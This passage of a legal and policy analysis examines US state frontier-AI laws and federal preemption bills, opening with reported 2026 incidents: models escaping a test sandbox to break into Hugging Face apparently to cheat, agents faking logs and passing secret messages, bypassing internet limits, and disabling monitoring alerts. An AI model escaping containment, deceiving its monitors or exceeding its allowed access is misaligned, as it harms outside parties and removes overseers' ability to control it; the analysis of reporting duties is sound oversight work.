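None of the three states requires a framework to include a rule about when the company would stop training. A legislature could require one and still let each company choose the threshold for stopping. A company could set the threshold so high that it would never have to stop, but it would have to publish that choice rather than omit the subject.

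## Incidents during training and testing in 2026, and what had to be reported

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, regardless of what it commits to in its own safety framework. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, one during testing and one during training, show how far this duty extends to unfinished or unreleased models.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after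 agent bypasses internet curbs*. Of the three laws, only California's was in force when either incident happened.

### The four kinds of incident

A developer has to report an event only if it fits one of four descriptions in SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
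2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

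KQED describes the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the fourth kind. That kind is the most likely to apply during training because it doesn't require any harm.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face attack, July | Training run, 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | No |
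| Loss of control, with death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt | No, for the same reason |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Possible, but harder to show |

The injury requirement excludes incidents like the July attack, in which OpenAI plainly lost control of its models. According to the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that this is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Each incident was reportable as a loss of control only if it injured someone.

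The attack came closer to the second kind in one respect. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this attack involved both. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and a risk of that size normally materializes only when harm on that scale occurs. The Attorney General could argue that the risk materialized as soon as the models escaped and attacked, so any resulting harm is enough. That reading would make the $1 billion figure nearly irrelevant. Stolen data might count as property damage, since SB 53's definition of property includes intangible property, but no reported loss from the attack comes near $1 billion.

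### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The evaluator METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September. Faking a log deceives whoever relies on it to monitor the agents, so this looks like a deceptive technique against the developer. Using stolen credentials at Hugging Face doesn't support the argument that a report was required, because it deceived a different company.

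It is less clear whether the exclusion for evaluations applies. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a company that removes a model's safety filters and tells it to break into protected systems is also inviting attacks on the monitoring. That argument is weaker for actions outside the test environment, where OpenAI hadn't asked the models to do anything.

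Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statements support a finding that it did. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But an attack on a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test, is much less serious than one that kills 50 people. SB 53 doesn't specify how large the increase in risk must be, or what to compare it with. The case for reporting the attack was therefore reasonable but not certain.

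The September incident is simpler in one way, because the exclusion mentions evaluations and not training. It doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during reinforcement learning unless the scoring of the model's attempts counts as an evaluation, and even then only if the developer designed the task to elicit deception. But getting past a restriction isn't necessarily deceptive. Disguising traffic as something permitted would probably count as deception, while finding an open connection and using it might not. It would also be difficult to show that a few queries to a chatbot materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI took the incident seriously enough to pause other training, but a company can do that as a precaution without believing that a catastrophe has become more likely.

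A later disclosure may fit the fourth kind better than either case. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. The monitoring was OpenAI's own, and the incident apparently happened outside a test. Whether OpenAI had to file a report would depend on how the agents did this and how much danger it revealed.

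### What a 72-hour deadline would change

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines wouldn't make either OpenAI incident reportable, because those laws use California's definitions. New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, lists the same four kinds of incident.

If the July attack qualified, and OpenAI knew enough by 21 July, when it announced the incident, a report would have been due in California by 5 August. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been due by 24 July. For the September incident, assuming OpenAI understood it the same day, a report would have been due by 5 October in California and by 23 September under a 72-hour rule.

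New York's reporting period could also begin earlier, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it, while California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A New York regulator might ask whether that activity was enough to support a reasonable belief, and OpenAI could reply that irregular activity isn't the same as evidence of deception. Under California's wording, a company that misread the early signs could more easily argue that it hadn't yet discovered an incident.

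### Is an unfinished model a frontier model?

All four descriptions refer to a frontier model, meaning one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. This definition is unlikely to have mattered in July. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. A developer must report an incident "pertaining to one or more" of its frontier models, so if Sol had passed the threshold, it would not matter whether the other model had.

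It matters more for the September run, when the model was still in training. On a strict reading, a model "was trained" only once its training has finished. A developer would then have no duty to report anything that happened during the run, however serious. SB 53 would only encourage reporting, as it does for models below the threshold. The Legislature's findings partly support this reading, because they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts".

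On the broader reading, a model becomes a frontier model once its training passes 10^26 operations, even if training continues. SB 53's definition of "deploy" supports this. It excludes giving a third party a frontier model for the main purpose of "developing or evaluating the frontier model", which would make little sense if a model still in development couldn't be a frontier model. An incident report must also state whether the event was associated with internal use, so the reporting duty can't be limited to the effects of released products. Companies also often keep training a model after they release it, so the strict reading would make it hard to say when any model was finished.

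The broader reading is better, but it doesn't cover a model that has not yet reached 10^26 operations. To cover such a model, a regulator would also have to argue that the definition of "frontier developer" treats a model as a frontier model from the start of training.

### Is a training run "internal use"?

Large frontier developers send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. If reinforcement learning and evaluations count as internal use, these summaries should cover any assessment of the risks from either.

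There are two good arguments that they don't count. First, the definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately. Second, SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Testing normally comes before that decision. If every test were internal use, a company would already be using the model to decide whether to use it, although the word "extensively" makes this less of a contradiction.

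On the other side of the argument, a model in reinforcement learning may write programs and send commands on the company's computers much as it would for an employee, and it can escape in much the same way. The framework must cover risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which fairly describes what happened in July. The narrower reading also leaves a gap in the incident form. A developer reporting an escape during training would have to answer that it wasn't associated with internal use, and the state might assume that a released product was involved.

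Evaluation more plausibly counts as internal use than training does. The definition of "deploy" mentions "developing or evaluating" a model, as if these were different activities. If evaluation isn't development, it fits most naturally under "use" in the list of activities that can create catastrophic risk. Lawyers would answer that the items in statutory lists often overlap.

The most workable distinction may be the one suggested earlier, between a model that does work for the company, such as scoring another model's attempts, and one that is only practising during its own training. Under this distinction, OpenAI would not have to include the September run in its summaries unless it was also using the model for other work, while the July evaluation might or might not have to be included. A careful developer would include both, since SB 53 doesn't prevent it from telling the state more than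 the law requires.

Even on the broadest reading, the summaries cover assessments, not incidents. If OpenAI assessed the risk of another escape after July, its next submission might have to include a summary of that assessment, but the duty wouldn't require a separate account of the attack.

### What the companies filed and what lawmakers said

California's emergency services office concluded that the July attack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR published its findings about faked logs later, in late August, so Snow may not have known about the evidence most relevant to the fourth kind of incident. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident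 involving an AI company reportable".

It is unknown whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. The company said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, which doesn't identify the emergency services office as one of them. It is also unknown whether OpenAI reported the September incident or covered either incident in its summaries. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in which models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Any reports they filed with the state aren't public either, because the state's channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, is confidential. The office's first yearly report, due from 2027, may not show whether anyone filed, because a total of zero could mean either that nobody did or that the office decided a filing didn't qualify.

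Public information about the more than 80 losses of control comes from Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation and lawsuit. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, the Los Angeles Times reported. In his complaint, he accuses the company of responding with "a smattering of publicly available information" and refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

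Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State Senator Scott Wiener defended the law to KQED in July as "meaningful and impactful", though he didn't consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That is plausible because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without deception, though OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased.

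Early in September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, in calling for AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They explained that progress in AI was likely to exceed "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They did not want the pact to replace legislation.

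Hugging Face's chief executive asked on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53, published later that month, would require developers to watch for certain conduct during training and evaluation, but the wording quoted by Engadget doesn't mention reports. The July attack would fit the amendment's description of that conduct, but the September queries to a chatbot probably wouldn't, because they aren't known to have exposed anyone's confidential information. Unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one in July and still have no clear duty to tell the state.

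## Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI development

OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would add a duty that applies during training, but several federal proposals would take away California's power to impose one. Since 2025, President Trump's administration and some members of Congress have tried to limit state regulation of AI. Most of their later proposals would let states regulate the use of AI but reserve regulation of its development for the federal government. Under such a law, California's power to enforce SB 53 could depend on whether a court thought the Act regulated development.

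Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt expressly by passing a statute that bars states from legislating on a subject, but the president can't do this alone. As of 1 December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute on AI development, so the three state laws still stood.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first major federal attempt to block state AI laws did not distinguish between development and use. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 43201(c) of the House version barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Hung (2026) lists the range of systems covered as one of the clause's ambiguities. But the clause clearly covered laws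 that require safety frameworks for frontier models, since such a requirement regulates an AI model in some way.

The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, says it would have replaced state laws specific to AI with "essentially nothing". Under the House wording, California could have passed SB 53 that September but could not have enforced it until 2035.

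The version that reached the Senate was milder and tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the ban, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The executive order and the White House framework

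Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, aims for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones" (quoted in WLF 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's blog). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, so this one relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous.

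The order's wording covers more than AI development. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws including those that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The three frontier laws could therefore become targets because they require companies to publish information, even if none of their provisions regulates training. A judge would still have to agree that the laws were unlawful.

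Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, Broadband Breakfast reported. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

The order also called for a legislative proposal, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework recommending that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development is inherently interstate. Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, described preemption as a give-and-take, with exceptions such as child safety and states' own purchasing.

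The framework creates no immediate duties for companies, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out, and state laws stay in force until Congress acts. The phrase "AI development" is too vague to show what would happen to SB 53. It could cover the whole Act or almost none of it, depending on whether requiring companies to publish a safety plan counts as regulating development.

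### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were more precise. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, its section 121 would block any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant everything a developer did with a model before deployment, including:

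- choosing the objectives for training or fine-tuning;
- training, fine-tuning or otherwise substantially modifying the weights;
- evaluating the model and deciding whether it met the safety or capability thresholds for deployment.

The last item matters most for the three state laws. The framework that SB 53 requires must describe capability thresholds, tests, and how the company reviews the results before it deploys a model. The draft classed all of that as development. A state law could therefore regulate "development" without setting any rules for pre-training or fine-tuning. Internal use of an unreleased model would also count as development, because it comes before deployment.

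California's best defence would be that a duty to publish a document about development is different from regulating development, especially since the draft says "specifically". The sponsors evidently expected that defence to fail, since *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the language "could" preempt all three laws.

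The draft preserved state laws on activities that take place upon or after deployment, so some state duties would have survived only in part. A developer might still have had to report an incident involving a released model to Illinois, but not an escape during training. New York could no longer have required an ownership statement before a company developed a model there, but it could still have required one before the company deployed it. It is unclear whether the draft would have preserved the transparency report requirement, because the report is due no later than deployment.

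In exchange, the draft included federal versions of the state duties. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks, and licensed outside auditors would have examined them every six months. Those auditors would have judged whether a company's protections were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own plan. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. The transparency and audit duties would have lapsed after three years, along with the ban on state laws.

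According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft set a revenue minimum even for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws do not. A new lab with hardly any revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without being subject to either the federal rules or the state rules about development.

### How far "development" reaches

Readers disagreed about how many state laws the clause would displace. Bullock thinks courts would read it broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles their meaning, but he expects judges to look at what a law does rather than how its drafters labelled it.

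His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. A federal statute prevented states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that the statute preempted the sales ban because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots would regulate development if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trained the model.

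*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the clause "extremely narrow". The missing word is "model". The draft defined an AI model as a set of learned weights, separate from the chatbots, hiring tools and other products built on those weights. Most state AI laws regulate the products. A chatbot company can usually comply by adding filters, age checks, warnings or human review, and many don't train models.

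The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes nearly the opposite view of the technology. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that rules against chatbots encouraging self-harm are development rules "by definition", because a company can comply only by training the model differently. That claim is too strong, since a filter can block many harmful answers without changing the model's weights. The group has a better case on discrimination. If a model discriminates by ranking some job applicants lower, there may be no forbidden word for a filter to catch, and the evidence of what went wrong may be in training records that only the developer holds.

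Despite this disagreement, Bullock and his critic both expect the clause to displace the three frontier laws. Bullock would accept losing them if Congress preempted only laws of this kind and replaced them with a strong federal regime. He judged the draft harmful on balance because it would also block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable.

ARI's argument could hurt the laws ARI wants to save. ARI calls all three "development-level laws by necessity" because only developers have the relevant information. A company asking a court to strike down SB 53 under section 121 could quote that phrase to support its case.

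### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It drops the test of whether a law regulates development. Section 9(b) prohibits states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

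This wording covers the main state duties whether or not they regulate training. California could lose even if it proved that SB 53 had never affected a training run, because the law requires incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

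The word "new," which the bill doesn't define, could defeat that aim. If it means obligations created after the federal Act passes, all three laws survive, because the states had enacted them by July 2026. If it means obligations that the federal Act doesn't already impose, states could keep duties that duplicate federal ones and would lose only those that go further. The sponsors' summary supports reading the clause to cover existing laws, but the summary is not part of the statute, and a judge might give "new" its ordinary meaning.

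The table assumes that "new" does not save the existing laws.

| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably displaced | Displaced |
| Follow that framework | Probably displaced for work before deployment | Unclear |
| Publish a transparency report at deployment | Arguable | Displaced, at least where it concerns catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | Probably displaced for incidents before deployment | Displaced |
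| Hire a yearly auditor (Illinois) | Probably displaced for work before deployment | Displaced |
| File an ownership statement before developing a model (New York, Illinois) | Probably displaced for development | Arguable |
| Protect whistleblowers | Arguable | Probably not displaced |

SB 53 influences training most through the duty to follow a framework, which is also the duty that is hardest to classify under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that pauses a training run as promised isn't disclosing anything, so California could argue that it may still punish a broken promise, even if it can no longer require the company to publish one. The developer would answer that the duty makes no sense without the published document, and that the federal bill has its own duty to follow a framework.

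A state law that directly restricts training methods might survive more easily than the milder laws that the literal wording removes. For example, a ban on using laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses as training data would require no disclosure, audit or incident report. Section 9 lets states keep their power over the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers about training, but this condition limits an exception and does not separately ban such obligations. A court might still find that the state law conflicted with the federal scheme.

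The same wording would affect two ideas before California's legislature differently. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models in training might survive, because monitoring is not one of the three subjects. The independent testing throughout training that Newsom's experts recommended would probably be barred, because it is a form of outside verification. A licence requirement for training runs would also be barred, at least if it were meant to reduce catastrophic risk, because the clause on audits includes any requirement to obtain approval as a condition of training.

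Section 9 would also bar state rules that the federal bill does not replace. It protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model of any size, but the federal duty to write a framework applies only to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Section 9 would therefore block a state from requiring a safety plan from a company whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, even though the bill would not require one.

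The bill would give the federal government a power over training that none of the three states has. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. The order could require particular safeguards, and it would normally extend to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained largely on the first one's outputs. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. Under the five-way test, this power is a condition on continuing a training run, with some control over the training method.

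The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are also broader than SB 53's. They count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report the Hugging Face attack.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists five sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Trahan's revision and the midterm elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill by late November. The new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one (floor preemption). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company lets its AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might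 go ahead without him.

Floor preemption would instead let states keep stricter requirements. Illinois could keep its audit requirement if it were stricter than the federal one, and New York could keep requiring more detailed frameworks. It can be hard to tell which law is stricter, though. The states define an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does, which makes their laws weaker on that point, but New York's 72-hour deadline might be shorter than a federal one. A court would need to know whether to compare whole laws, single duties or parts of a duty.

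The provisions on self-improvement would come closer to regulating training than most state requirements do. State laws cover a model's work on its successor mainly through the undefined term "internal use". The federal plan would directly require companies to disclose and audit this work but, as reported, would not prohibit it.

The midterm elections on 3 November made a bill of this kind more likely to get a hearing. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker in January. In June, the Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI rejected the earlier draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Floor preemption would address one of the main complaints about that draft.

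Republican votes will still matter because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Obernolte's absence is therefore a problem for Trahan, even though Republicans will be in the minority. H.R. 9925 will also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

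The elections may also lead to more state laws for Congress to debate. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of preemption point out that AI development crosses state lines. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". Obernolte wants a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that fifty different sets of rules could make America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Business Software Alliance and the Information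 Technology Industry Council, both industry groups, supported the June draft.

The patchwork argument is weaker for the three frontier laws than for AI law generally, because the laws share most of their text and a company can comply with all three at once. The argument would be stronger if states started to regulate training methods, because a company can show different warnings to users in Ohio and Texas but can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state.

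Bullock argues for federal action even if the states aren't in conflict, because federal agencies have far more expertise and money than a state and can write detailed rules. Illinois gave no agency a clear power to set audit standards, so he fears that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome to the companies that pay them. As an example of what happens without legislation, he cites the administration's use of export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

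Opponents of these efforts include Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman. He told Roll Call that states had protected families "even as Congress has stalled on creating guardrails", and he objected that the June draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed removing any of the states' authority over AI development. Supporters of the state laws can also argue that the laws require little beyond disclosure, audits and honesty, so Congress has no heavy burden to remove.

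That last argument describes the three laws fairly, but it fits poorly with ARI's claim that all the core safety work happens during development. If the laws only require documents, giving them up in exchange for stronger federal duties would be a small loss compared with losing the power to pass stricter laws later. The centre-right think tank American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also asks whether the draft leaves states enough room, and where development stops and deployment begins.

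### Training in another state

Even if Congress doesn't act, a developer could challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily. The developer could argue that California has no authority to regulate a training run in Texas. New York's law covers only models with a link to the state, which may help it satisfy the doctrine.

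The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Most of the farms were in other states, so the law mainly changed how farmers elsewhere raised pigs. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is automatically invalid if, in practice, it controls business in other states. A divided Court also dismissed the claim that the burden on trade was too great for the law's benefits.

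This helps the three frontier laws because they treat local and out-of-state companies alike, and writing a framework is a small expense for a company that can afford a frontier training run. A developer that trains in Texas and sells access in California is in much the same position as the pork producers.

But *Ross* concerned goods sold in California. SB 53 doesn't state a geographical limit, so read literally it could cover a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there. California's case for regulating that company would be much weaker. A rule about training methods would also face a more serious challenge, even if it applied only to models sold in the state. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the California market, but one training run serves the whole country, so one state's rule could become the national rule. A majority of the justices in *Ross* thought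 courts could still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

California lost the slaughterhouse case because a federal statute contained a preemption clause, which the state could not get around with a sales ban. With no such statute in *Ross*, California could change farming in other states by regulating sales in its own market. If Congress enacted a clause like section 121, states would lose much of the power over AI development that *Ross* allows them.

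### Compelled speech and xAI's suit

The First Amendment is a more immediate problem for laws that make companies publish information, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as forbid it. The nearest test so far concerns AB 2013, a separate California law on training data. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including the sources, whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether any of it is synthetic. Under the five-way test, AB 2013 is a disclosure law, and it covers training much more directly than SB 53 does.

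Elon Musk's xAI sued California's Attorney General over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court.

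Courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Commercial speech gets less protection. If a law requires a business to disclose only factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, a court may apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, the disclosure requirement must mainly be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

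Bernal thought AB 2013 probably compelled only commercial speech, because the summaries help people decide whether to use or rely on a model, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. According to Lawfare, however, he applied a stricter review than courts have traditionally given disclosure laws and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

The appeal could affect other AI transparency laws, including future ones, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, supports California in this case. It argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. Another brief, *XAI LLC v Bonta*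 (2026), urges the court to apply the *Zauderer* test. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected an opinion before the end of the year.

SB 53's basic transparency report looks less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013. It lists a product's uses, languages and restrictions for customers, much as a label does. The frameworks and risk assessments are more vulnerable because a company has to explain what it considers dangerous and how it judges that danger, and those are partly matters of opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California probably could not force online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that it probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

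California could argue that those cases are different because they concerned what people say and read online, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires for the state's emergency office don't inform customers, so the state could not use Bernal's reasoning about buyers to defend them and would have to rely on its interest in public safety.

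The other two claims apply less well to the three frontier laws. All three let companies redact trade secrets, which makes it harder to argue that the state has taken them. A company might complain that a duty to describe its "approach" to risk is vague, but the vagueness mostly benefits the company.

The free speech cases and the preemption bills give states opposing incentives. To survive a clause like section 121, California would want a court to see SB 53 as a disclosure law that does not regulate development. Against a First Amendment claim, it would do better to emphasize the parts that regulate conduct, such as the requirements to follow a framework and protect whistleblowers. A ban on certain training data would raise less of a compelled speech problem than a duty to describe the data, but it would clearly regulate development.

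xAI's suit targets AB 2013 and none of the three frontier laws, and it is uncertain whether any other suit challenges them. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind the federal courts that hear a challenge to SB 53. Federal courts in New York and Illinois could follow its reasoning or reject it.
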